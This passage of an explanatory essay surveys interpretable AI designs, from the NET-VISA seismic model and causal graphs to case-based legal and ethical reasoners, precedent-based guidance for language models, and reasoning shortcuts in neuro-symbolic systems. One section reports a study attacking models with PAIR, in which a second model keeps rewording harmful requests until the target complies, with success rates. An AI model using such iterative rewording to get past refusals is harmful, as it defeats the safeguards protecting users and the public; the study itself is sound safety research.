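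They tested the system on a week of data containing 832 events that human analysts had identified. NET-VISA found 88.5% of them, and the automated system then in use found 69.7%. NET-VISA therefore missed about 60% fewer events, and it did so without reporting more false ones. Denser regional networks also confirmed some events that NET-VISA had found and the analysts had missed. According to the treaty organisation's annual report, CTBTO (2026), a working group agreed in 2025 that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list of events instead of the older system's. This is good evidence that a readable model can outperform a complex, carefully tuned program in real use, but the test did not include a neural network, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with one.

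The explicit assumptions help someone check the system. A treaty official might worry, for example, that NET-VISA would dismiss a bomb test in a region that has no earthquakes. The official can easily find the term that covers this, which puts 99.9% of the model's weight on places near past events and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the globe to allow for explosions anywhere. The official can also check how much the term matters in a particular case. For North Korea's test in February 2013, location contributed −12.7 to a total score of 821.5, so the remote site made almost no difference.

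Weak assumptions are equally easy to trace. The model treats all depths down to 700 kilometres as equally likely, and the researchers warned that this would reduce its accuracy in areas known for deep earthquakes. Of the 12 events between 500 and 600 kilometres down, NET-VISA found five and the older system found seven. Twelve events are too few to be sure of a real weakness, but the suspected cause is a single assumption that a seismologist could replace.

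### Russell's case for well-founded AI

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wants to build general-purpose AI on such foundations. In Schmidt Sciences' 2023 interview *Community Perspective*, he calls a system "well-founded" if people can understand rigorously how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he proposed building systems from parts that people understand, combined in ways they understand, so that engineers could analyse the whole as they analyse an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant.

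An earlier essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), gives the fullest version of the argument. Russell predicted that within a decade the field would move back towards modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning kept mainly to connect them to raw sensory data. One reason was that deep learning generalised poorly, which might cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail. He also argued that people can examine a modular system's explicit knowledge and reasoning, that prior knowledge lets it learn from few examples, and that designers can improve it by adding knowledge instead of collecting more data.

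The forecast still has years left, but since 2022 developers have come to rely more on large neural networks. The complaints about performance are now the most outdated. Russell called the language understanding of that period's systems "brittle and often parrot-like", which no longer describes the best language models. The argument about transparency does not depend on the forecast. NET-VISA supports the claim about prior knowledge. When stations surrounded an event, NET-VISA and the older system both found all 55 events. When the stations all lay in roughly the same direction from the event, NET-VISA found 77.0% of events and the older system found 48.8%, because the seismology stated in NET-VISA's model helped most where data were scarce.

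However, NET-VISA does one job, and scientists already understood the physics involved. Nobody has shown that the approach extends to general-purpose systems. Schmidt Sciences' page *Stuart Russell* calls Russell's research project an "alternative bet to modern deep learning". The page lists five papers from 2023 and 2024, including one about probabilistic programs and one about how a chess-playing neural network looks ahead.

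One objection is that nobody could write down everything a general-purpose system needs to know. Russell replies that people need not write modular representations by hand, since science is itself a modular body of knowledge that people learned from data. But a machine would have to learn which variables exist and how they connect, as well as the probabilities. In the 2015 article, Russell wrote that little was known about how to do this with a feasible amount of computation. A letter in Communications of the ACM objected that researchers who combine logic with statistics had already developed many such methods. Even if these methods work well, a learned graph may be harder to interpret than one drawn by an expert.

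### What a learned graph leaves open

Suppose a survey records whether people worry a lot, sleep badly and feel low. Worry and low mood tend to occur together, but among people who sleep equally badly there is no connection between them. Three graphs fit this pattern, and they disagree about what would happen if a treatment cured people's bad sleep:

| Graph | Effect of curing bad sleep |
|---|---|
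| worry → bad sleep → low mood | mood improves, worry does not |
| low mood → bad sleep → worry | worry improves, mood does not |
| worry ← bad sleep → low mood | both improve |

The survey cannot show which graph is right. Write W for worry, S for bad sleep and M for low mood. The probability of W and S together is P(W) × P(S | W), which equals P(S) × P(W | S), so either variable can come first. The same holds for S and M. The three factorisations are therefore equal:

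P(W) P(S | W) P(M | S) = P(M) P(S | M) P(W | S) = P(S) P(W | S) P(M | S)

Each possible set of survey answers has the same probability under all three graphs. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that even unlimited observed data could not distinguish graphs that are equivalent in this way. There can be many such graphs. If every pair of variables has a direct link, any ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph, so there are six graphs for three variables and more than 3.6 million for ten.

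Data can determine the direction of some arrows. The survey data rule out a fourth graph, in which worry and low mood independently cause bad sleep, because then worry and low mood would be unrelated in the population. Rain and the sprinkler follow that pattern, so with enough weather records a learner could recover the direction of both arrows. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved the general rule, cited in *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021), that two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unlinked variables point to the same third one.

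Any of the equivalent graphs will do for predictions about people like those in the survey. But if a system has to act, its world model must also predict the effects of its actions, and here three equally well-supported models predict three different effects of the same treatment. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes two ways to resolve this. Researchers can make extra assumptions about the mathematical form of the dependencies, or they can run experiments. Treating the sleep of a random half of the participants would show which of the three graphs is right, but seismologists cannot run a comparable experiment on earthquakes.

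A learned network can also contain hidden variables, which the learner adds to explain why observed ones tend to occur together. Suppose a city's records cover umbrellas, full gutters and wet ground but not rain. A learner may add a hidden yes-or-no variable with arrows to all three. This variable would probably correspond to rain, but it has no name, like the invented predicate inv1 in the grandparent program. Its "yes" and "no" are also arbitrary, because swapping them and adjusting the tables to match leaves every prediction unchanged. A person has to study the tables to name the variable, and "rain" may be slightly wrong if it also covers melting snow.

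An arrow also does not have to represent a cause. A barometer falls before a storm, so a network with only these two variables needs an arrow between them, even though forcing the needle down would not cause a storm. Both depend on air pressure, which the network omits. A missing variable is harder to spot in a network learned from the pneumonia records that made asthma look protective. That network could have an arrow from asthma to survival, which would point the right way, since surviving pneumonia does not cause asthma. But the graph would omit the aggressive treatment that connects the two, and only readers who already knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma would notice.

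## Case-based reasoning: decisions justified by precedents

A hospital could also leave its pneumonia records as they are and use case-based reasoning, which would suggest for each new patient the treatments that had worked for the most similar earlier patients. A doctor who opened the record of a surviving asthma patient would then see the aggressive treatment that the graph left out, as long as the hospital had recorded it. The designers do not have to find general rules or draw a graph, and the program justifies each decision with a precedent, a past case that anyone can read. It is harder to check why the program treated that case as the relevant one.

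### How a case-based system reaches a decision

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve: find the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse: copy the old solution, or adapt it to the differences between the cases.
3. Revise: test the proposed solution and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain: store whatever is likely to help with later problems.

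CHEF, a program that planned recipes, went through all four steps. It retrieved a recipe, changed it to suit the new request and tested the result in an internal model of cooking. If the model predicted a problem, for example soggy vegetables, CHEF looked for the cause, added steps to prevent it and stored the failure so it could anticipate the same problem later.

The method suits work that people do well without being able to state rules for it. From 1990, Lockheed used a case-based system to decide which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven. There was no theory of how to do this, and only a few experienced employees knew how. At General Dynamics, a rule-based program for choosing and fitting ship valves proved brittle and hard to maintain, so the company turned to a case-based one. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the case-based system cut the cost of handling such problems by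 about 10% compared with manual procedures.

To retrieve a case, the system needs a measure of similarity. A simple one describes each case by numerical features and adds up the differences, after multiplying each by a weight for that feature's importance. With two features, the distance between a new case x and a stored case c is

d(x, c) = w₁|x₁ − c₁| + w₂|x₂ − c₂|

Suppose a hospital uses this measure to decide whether to release patients' records to researchers. It scores each request from 0 to 1 on two features, the expected medical benefit of the research and how clearly the patients consented. A new request scores (0.9, 0.2), which means great benefit and little sign of consent. The hospital has two precedents, case A (0.8, 0.9), where it permitted the release, and case B (0.4, 0.2), where it refused.

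| Weights (benefit, consent) | Distance to A (permitted) | Distance to B (refused) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40 | permit |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10 | refuse |

An inspector can see which precedent decided a request and what would have changed the outcome. With the first pair of weights, the decision rests on A, and the new request differs from A mainly in consent. If the hospital deletes A, B becomes the nearest case and the system refuses. If the hospital keeps A but adds a refused request at (0.9, 0.4), that case is only 0.04 away, and the system again refuses. Adding or deleting a case affects only the requests for which it is the nearest precedent. By contrast, to find out exactly what one training example contributed to a neural network, someone would have to retrain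 the network without it, and any of its weights might change.

But the same precedents lead to opposite decisions in the two rows of the table. Two doctors could agree that the hospital decided A and B correctly and still disagree about the new request, because one cares more about medical benefit and the other about consent. If the two weights add up to 1, the system permits the release whenever the weight on benefit is above about 0.64. The value judgement is in the weights, so someone who reads only the cases will miss it.

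Zhang, in *Static and Dynamic Feature Weighting in Case-Based Reasoning (CBR)*, complains that setting weights by hand is informal, inaccurate and laborious. Weights can instead be learned. PATDEX, a system for diagnosing technical faults, kept a table of weights linking features to diagnoses and adjusted them after each success or failure, using a method borrowed from neural networks. People can still read such a table, because each weight belongs to a named feature and a named diagnosis. But nobody can give a reason for the weights, because nobody chose them. That may not matter for a broken machine, where the repair either works or doesn't, but it matters more when the weights determine how much benefit justifies overriding consent.

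### Legal arguments without weights

Lawyers face the same problem, since most disputes resemble different precedents in different respects. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that produced arguments for both sides of trade secret disputes. *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) explains that HYPO put off assigning weights to competing factors for as long as possible and compared them symbolically instead.

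Suppose a company sues a former employee for passing on a manufacturing process. The employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, which favours the company, but the company had already described the process to a possible buyer, which favours the employee. A precedent that shares both factors is more relevant than one that shares only the agreement, and this comparison doesn't require weighting the factors. If the company won in the more relevant precedent, the company's lawyer will cite it. The employee's lawyer can then distinguish it by pointing to something that helped the company in the earlier case and is missing here, such as a bribe, or can cite another precedent in which the employee won.

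If one precedent shares only the agreement and another shares only the disclosure, neither is more relevant, so HYPO could offer both. In the hospital example, a program like HYPO would cite A for releasing the records and B for refusing. The reader could see the conflict of values, which the weighted distance hides, but would still have to resolve it.

HYPO represented most factors as scales running from one side's strongest position to the other's. CATO, which Ashley later developed with Vincent Aleven to teach law students, simplified them to factors that are either present or absent and always favour the same side. It also arranged them in a hierarchy, which gives a lawyer another way to answer the objection that a precedent differs from the new case. If the company in the precedent had stamped its documents "secret" and the company in the new case had only locked its laboratory, the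 lawyer could reply that both are evidence of efforts to protect the secret. CATO generated such arguments but did not predict the winner. A successor, Issue-Based Prediction, predicted outcomes by comparing the factors on each issue and combining the results in a logical tree.

A reader can check every step of a CATO argument except the first, in which an analyst outside the program reads the facts and decides which factors are present. Some disputes depend entirely on that decision. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case from 1805, one man was hunting a fox when another killed and took it, and the court had to decide whether pursuing an animal counted as possessing it. A program that starts from "possession: yes" or "possession: no" receives the disputed point as an input. This is another instance of the grounding problem, and here the analyst has to solve it.

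### Comparing ethical dilemmas

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) applied similar ideas to dilemmas about honesty. In one example, a young lawyer called Victor has to decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled this kind of transaction. In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers mid-season that the star player, Sammie, is three months too old.

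Truth-Teller receives each story as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for the actions, rather than as text, and compares the two networks in four phases. It first aligns the reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about the inexperience, and Terry's opponents have a right to a game played by the rules, so the program matches these as two forms of fairness. Terry's reason to set the children an example of honesty has no match. The program next qualifies the reasons, for instance by strengthening Victor's reason because clients place great trust in their lawyers. It then selects the similarities and differences that would support an argument, and finally writes them up in English.

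In this example the program finds arguments on both sides. Victor has a stronger duty of fairness, but Terry's reasons for honesty are entirely principled and unselfish, while Victor may also hope to win the client's goodwill. The program does not conclude that either of them should speak up. It also calls the advantage that Terry's team gains from silence "probably small", which is doubtful because the player is the star. A reader can notice this weak step because the program states it explicitly.

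Five professional ethicists scored Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. Such scores can show whether an expert finds a comparison sensible, but not whether it would help anyone make a better decision.

SIROCCO, a later program, addressed the vagueness of ethical principles. A principle such as "protect the public" does not specify which facts make it relevant, so nobody can simply deduce a decision from it. But experts often connect a principle to specific facts when they explain their decisions in particular cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) treats these connections as a definition of the principle by example. Given a new case, SIROCCO uses them to retrieve principles and past cases that may bear on it. In McLaren's tests, SIROCCO outperformed both a version without this information and an ordinary full-text search program,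 so the experts' connections contained useful information about when a principle applies. But SIROCCO only finds material for an analysis, and a person still has to weigh it.

### Precedents as guidance for language models

Language models have revived interest in case-based reasoning because they can read a dilemma in plain English, without an analyst to encode it first. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sets out the main political argument for using cases. People can often agree about a particular case when they cannot agree on a principle or on what it means, so a collection of judged cases might express the values of a diverse public better than a list of principles would. In the hospital example, the two doctors agree about both precedents, which supports the first half of this argument. But their agreement does not settle the next request, which casts some doubt on the second half.

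In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build such a collection to complement the written constitutions that some developers use in training. They began with 33 legal questions that someone might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified facts that would affect which kind of answer was appropriate, such as whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then varied these facts to produce new versions of the questions. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data for themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate five kinds of response, from a refusal to a detailed answer that cites specific laws.

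This is a proposal for collecting judgments, and it includes no test of whether a model that uses them behaves better. The judgments are easier to inspect because the experts have to name the differences that matter. These named differences serve the same purpose as HYPO's factors, and people can dispute them before any model uses the cases.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written rules. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic social media posts would seem to two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse. For each new item, the system retrieved 15 earlier ones, and a person or a language model marked which were true precedents. The system then derived its decision from the outcomes of those precedents. The comparison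 groups used published guidelines instead.

Precedents brought decisions closer to the groups' own judgments in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. They made no significant difference in the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole. The precedents had to be binding to help. In those four groups, people who read the same cases but could decide as they liked did no better than people with rules.

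These are large effects, and they support the claim that cases can convey standards that a community has never managed to write down. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the precedents and the correct answers came from the same collections of past judgments, while the guidelines were whatever already existed. The study therefore does not show that precedents would beat a carefully written set of rules. Matching past judgments also means repeating any prejudice or error in them.

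The retrieval step was harder to inspect than the weighted distance in the hospital example. Chen and Zhang used embeddings, in which a neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The individual numbers don't correspond to named features. An inspector can see which comments the system retrieved and which it accepted as precedents, but cannot look up a weight on "insult" or "advertising" to find out why those comments counted as close. It is even harder to notice a relevant precedent that the system failed to retrieve. When a language model selects the precedents, it gives only a yes or no for each one, so an inspector cannot see why it accepted a case either.

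Another way to use cases is to train a model on them. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared a long set of safety rules with a short, general rule accompanied by example cases. They tried both in the instructions given to a model and in training on 500 harmful requests. Then they attacked the models with PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the first one complies. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

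| Model and method | No safety reasoning added | Long rules | Short rule with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, instructions | 44 | 78 | 72 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, instructions | 34 | 59 | 55 |
| Deepthought-8B, instructions | 84 | 56 | 48 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, training | 44 | 38 | 30 |
| Deepthought-8B, training | 84 | 80 | 79 |

Cases did better than long rules in every row, although in the LLaMA models both did worse than no instructions at all. The study also replaced the long rulebook with a short rule when it added cases, so the gain may come partly from the shorter rule. A further version with reinforcement learning (training by reward) cut the figure for LLaMA-3-8B to 20% and made the model slightly more willing to answer harmless questions. However, the training rewarded any refusal that came with some reasoning, without checking whether the model had applied a case correctly. These are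 small models from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

Training a network on cases gives up the main advantage of case-based reasoning for inspectability. The network stores what it learns from the cases in its weights and doesn't look up a precedent when it answers, so nobody can check which case a refusal rests on, or delete one case and see which decisions change. Both checks remain possible if the model consults a library of cases for each decision, but the library has to be stored and searched.

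Even with such a library, the system often has to adapt what it retrieves. A moderator can copy the decision "remove" from one comment to another, but the game company's owner needs advice that fits that company. In the proposed repository, the precedent would determine only what kind of answer is appropriate, and the language model would still have to write it. A reader could confirm that general legal information was allowed without being able to trace how the model arrived at particular advice.

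Some older systems made this step explicit. CASEY, which diagnosed heart failure, adapted the causal explanation of an earlier patient's illness to fit a new patient. Each of its adaptation rules matched a difference between the patients to a change in the explanation. But Aamodt and Plaza point out that adapting solutions this way requires a strong model of the domain. Designers who want readable adaptation therefore have to write down much of the general knowledge that cases were supposed to make unnecessary.

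## Neuro-symbolic systems: explicit rules over learned concepts

Designers of neuro-symbolic systems also write down general knowledge, but as rules that the system applies directly. The rules use concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", which a neural network identifies in raw data such as camera images, a job that a human analyst did for CATO. The premise that symbols mean what their names say is especially open to doubt here, because developers usually train the network without labelled examples of the concepts. In some experiments, systems misidentified nearly every concept while still getting nearly all their answers right.

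### From image to answer

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the standard design with a simplified driving task. The concept extractor, a neural network, takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability for each concept, say 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.9 for a red light. A reasoning layer then derives the answer from the concepts and the stated knowledge K, which here is the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". The probability of an answer y for an image x is

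P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every concept assignment c that, together with K, entails y

In the example, three assignments entail stopping. A pedestrian and a red light together have probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, a red light alone has 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a pedestrian alone has 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92.

To train the system, developers usually supply images and correct answers but not concept labels, because those labels are expensive to collect. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct answer, while K stays fixed. DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this kind, is trained this way. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, the sum has more than two million terms, so DeepProbLog first converts the rules into a more compact form.

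The design is meant to ensure that answers obey the rules, because any answer that conflicts with the predicted concepts gets a probability of zero. It is also meant to explain answers in named concepts, so an engineer can see that the car stopped because the network predicted a red light. Engineers should also be able to reuse the same concepts with new rules. Some variants offer weaker guarantees. The Semantic Loss, for example, penalises rule-breaking only during training, so the network may still break the rules on new images.

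### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still stops, which is the correct answer, so training doesn't correct the error. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo et al., 2023) named such cases reasoning shortcuts, in which a model assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still gives correct final answers in training. The paper also proved that a model reaches the best possible training score as long as its concepts entail the right answer for every example, even if those concepts are wrong.

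The driving rule allows many shortcuts. The four possible situations are no pedestrian and no red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. Suppose all four occur in training and the network can learn any mapping from the true situation to the reported one. It must report the first situation correctly, or the car would stop for no reason. But it can report each of the other three as any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings get every answer right, and only one is intended. In general, M situations that share an answer multiply the number of such mappings by M to the power M, which is ten billion for ten situations. More data of the same kind would not help, because the training set already covers every situation.

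Problems appear when the rules change. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that, in an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light if there is no pedestrian. Someone steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. Of the 27 mappings, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. A formal proof would not rule this out. Engineers could prove that the ambulance always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian", but that output may not correspond to people.

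Shortcuts can also build up over a series of tasks. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a system has to determine whether two objects have the same colour. It first trains on grey and red objects and learns both colours correctly. It then trains only on green and blue ones, and can get every answer right by treating green as grey and blue as red. If it does, it will later classify a grey object and a green one as the same colour.

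### When shortcuts arise

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's design. The rules would allow no shortcuts if the driving system had to give a different answer in each of the four situations, but the rule "pedestrian or red light" allows 26.

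The training data affects whether a system can get the sums right while misreading the digits. Suppose a system learns to read handwritten digits from images of 4 and 5, labelled with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2, labelled 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading. The first is correct only if the system reads the 5 as 5. Given that, 4 + 5 = 9 determines the 4, 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then determines the 2.

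The objective matters because it normally rewards only correct answers. The network's design also matters, since a flexible network can learn any mapping, but one that processes each digit separately cannot, for example, swap the two digits of a sum.

In experiments, systems did learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system to add two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. They collected 30 models of each type that gave near-perfect answers. Between 83% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut when one network read both digits at once, but none had when the network read each digit separately.

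Separate reading was not enough when the data were incomplete. In another test, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, chosen so that a network could exchange the even digits for odd ones without getting a sum wrong. They also tested DeepProbLog on a fuller version of the driving task, with real street scenes and 21 concepts. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses and here runs from 0 to 100:

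| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding digits, 16 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding digits, 16 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Guessing digits at random would score about 10 on concepts, so scores near zero mean the networks had settled on a consistent but wrong code. The driving result is less clear, because street scenes are hard to read and some of the errors are probably ordinary mistakes. But a different kind of model, trained with concept labels, scored 62.1 on the same concepts, while the score on answers was almost unchanged (70.8). For some driving decisions, DeepProbLog also reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene. These results all come from benchmarks, and Marconato and colleagues concede in their 2026 overview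 that it is difficult to say how common shortcuts are in real applications.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

Developers would like to know before training whether their rules allow a shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. Suppose a system is given four images, showing the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and only two rules: the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Even if the system must read each image as a different digit, eight readings satisfy both rules. The first image can be read as any of the four digits, which determines the fourth, and the remaining two digits can be assigned to the other images in either order.

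Swapping two digits in a valid reading reveals a shortcut if the rules still hold, but this check can miss other shortcuts. Suppose three images must show successive digits, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but replacing each digit with the next one turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 0, which satisfies every rule.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that searches for every alternative reading. They proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules, but their search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. The program stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, and both driving benchmarks reached that limit. The problem may be smaller than those counts suggest, because the researchers used only a handful of invented examples for each driving task, and a full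 training set could rule out many of the shortcuts.

They also tried to repair the rules by stating the correct meaning of one network output at a time. The arithmetic tasks needed one or two such statements. The driving task from the 2023 experiments needed 21, one for each output, so under these sparse rules the designers had to supply every meaning. The other driving benchmark still had shortcuts when the program stopped after 100 rounds.

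### What the remedies cost

The counting argument for the simplified driving task also shows how much each remedy could achieve if it worked perfectly:

| What developers add | Mappings left, of 27 |
|---|---|
| Training examples from emergencies | 4 |
| Labels for pedestrians in every image | 4 |
| Labels for pedestrians and red lights in every image | 1 |
| A requirement to reconstruct the image from the concepts | 6 |
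| A separate detector for each concept, blind to the other | 1 |

**Labelled concepts** are the most direct remedy. Sometimes a few well-chosen labels are enough. In the four-image puzzle, someone who learns that the first image is a 0 can work out that the fourth is a 3, and one more label identifies the other two. But in the worst case, developers have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Labels from large pretrained models would be cheaper but would contain errors.

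On the driving task, labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its answer score from 71.4 to 68.2. The concepts behind left turns stayed unreliable because their labels were poor. On the 16-pair addition task, DeepProbLog's concept score was still 0.1 with labels alone, but it rose to 88.0 when an extra term also encouraged the network to use all the digits. The Semantic Loss reached only 41.5 with the same combination.

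Training on **several tasks at once** forces the concepts to work under different rules. When Marconato and colleagues trained the Semantic Loss only to add a few pairs of digits, it scored 99.5 on answers and 0.0 on concepts. When they trained it to both add and multiply the same pairs, both scores were close to 100. But someone has to find a suitable second task and collect answers for it. Asking which digit is larger would be a poor second task for the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, because the system could still answer correctly while reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 4 and the 2 as 1. In the ambulance example, emergency data would teach the network to tell pedestrians from red lights, but the network could still confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light.

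**Reconstruction** adds a second network that must redraw the image from the extracted concepts and details of style such as handwriting. This prevents the concept extractor from giving two different situations the same concepts, because the second network would not have enough information to redraw both correctly. It does not prevent the extractor from swapping concepts. If the extractor always labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the second network can learn the same code and still draw the right picture. On the 16-pair task, where the risk was swapping even and odd digits, reconstruction left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1 and lowered its answer score. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the system would first have to separate each pedestrian from the background.

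Separate detectors have a similar practical problem, because the system needs a way to choose which part of a photograph goes to which detector. According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tested four remedies, including concept labels, on the full driving task, and none removed every shortcut.

Where shortcuts remain, **a system can show which of its concepts are ambiguous**. A method called BEARS trains several concept extractors to give correct answers while differing as much as possible in the concepts they use. One might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, but all of them have to match on any concept that the rules and data determine. The average of their outputs is therefore uncertain only where a shortcut is possible. Five to ten extractors are enough in practice. Training them takes more compute and does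 not correct any concept, but users can see which explanations to distrust and developers can see which concepts to label first.

A single network usually cannot give this warning, because most systems treat the concepts as independent given the image. Suppose there is a pedestrian in the road, and the network expresses uncertainty between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" by giving each concept a probability of 0.5. The formula then assigns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the case with neither, so "go" gets a probability of 25%. Training penalises the probability given to "go", which pushes the network towards a confident choice that may be wrong.

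### What researchers still expect from the design

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, November 2026) followed a workshop at the CNRS, France's national research centre. It names matching neural and symbolic meanings as one of the field's two major challenges, alongside the amount of computation required. It illustrates the matching problem with a system that is given three images of digits and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. The system can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0.

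They consider several partial solutions besides labels. Users can correct a system's concepts as it runs, but only if they understand those concepts. Developers train language models on human preferences, but this kind of training mostly shapes behaviour and does not ensure that a system's internal symbols acquire their intended meanings.

Marra and colleagues still expect efficiency gains. If rules supply part of the knowledge, the network has less to learn and might be smaller and need less data. They present this as a hypothesis, with some support from narrow tasks. For example, systems trained jointly with symbolic rules on short multi-digit additions handled longer ones better than purely neural systems did.

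The expected safety benefit comes mainly from shields, layers that check each proposed action against a formal specification and block or repair any that violate it. A training penalty only discourages bad actions, so a model may still take them when other rewards outweigh the penalty. A shield can rule them out, but only if its assumptions about perception and the environment hold. Explanations are similarly limited because they accurately show how the rules led from the concepts to the answer, but not how the network arrived at the concepts.

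These benefits are therefore most secure where the system does not have to recognise anything. In protein design, a program can check a limit on the number of a certain amino acid by counting. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, a neural network proposes proofs and a checker accepts or rejects them. The checker works on formal text in which every symbol is already defined. A shield for a car is less secure because it can block a move towards a pedestrian only if the network detects the pedestrian.

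## Whether readable parts stay readable in a large learned system

A system built entirely from rules or graph nodes would not need a neural network to detect pedestrians, and anyone could read its symbols. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such a system would be no easier to interpret than a deep learning system, because the names of its symbols don't affect what it does. Other writers doubt that any system as large as a language model could stay readable.

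### A graph without its labels

The rain and sprinkler network illustrates Wentworth's point. If we rename "rain" as x17, "sprinkler" as x4 and "wet ground" as x9 but leave the tables unchanged, every probability stays the same, because the program never used the English words. Wentworth adds that the same code could model something else, such as how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep.

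Someone given only the renamed version would have to work out what x17 stands for by comparing its values with events in the world. Wentworth thinks interpretability consists of this work. Researchers studying a neural network count it as a success to find a neuron that reliably responds to trees. The equivalent task for a graph is to check, without relying on the label, whether a node labeled "tree" really tracks trees, and people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. Wentworth even sees an advantage in neural networks, because they have no labels that a reader could mistake for knowledge.

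Before deep learning, McDermott (1976) complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that AI researchers misled themselves about what they had built by giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's suggestion that researchers call a program's main loop G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in how benchmarks are named, since a program can score well on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

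A renamed symbol is easier to interpret if it refers to something inside the computer than if it refers to something outside it. If someone renames the list operation "first element" as p3, a reader can run p3 on "laura", get *l*, and recover the meaning after a few more trials. To interpret a renamed "pedestrian" symbol, the reader needs street scenes and independent knowledge of which ones contain people.

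### What names and structure are still worth

A node's name can still be evidence of what the node represents, depending on where the name came from. The expert who filled in Pathfinder's probabilities for a disease had that disease in mind and chose the numbers to fit it. When a program estimates a table from weather records, the node "rain" stands for whatever the weather station recorded as rain. One reply to Wentworth therefore draws the line between hand-designed and learned systems. A person could also design a neural network by hand, choosing a meaning for each neuron and setting the weights to match, and that network would be readable too.

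By this standard, names are least useful when a system learns its own parts, as in the driving systems whose "pedestrian" output was vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts. Meaningful names helped students follow learned rules, but wrong names would presumably also make them easier to misread.

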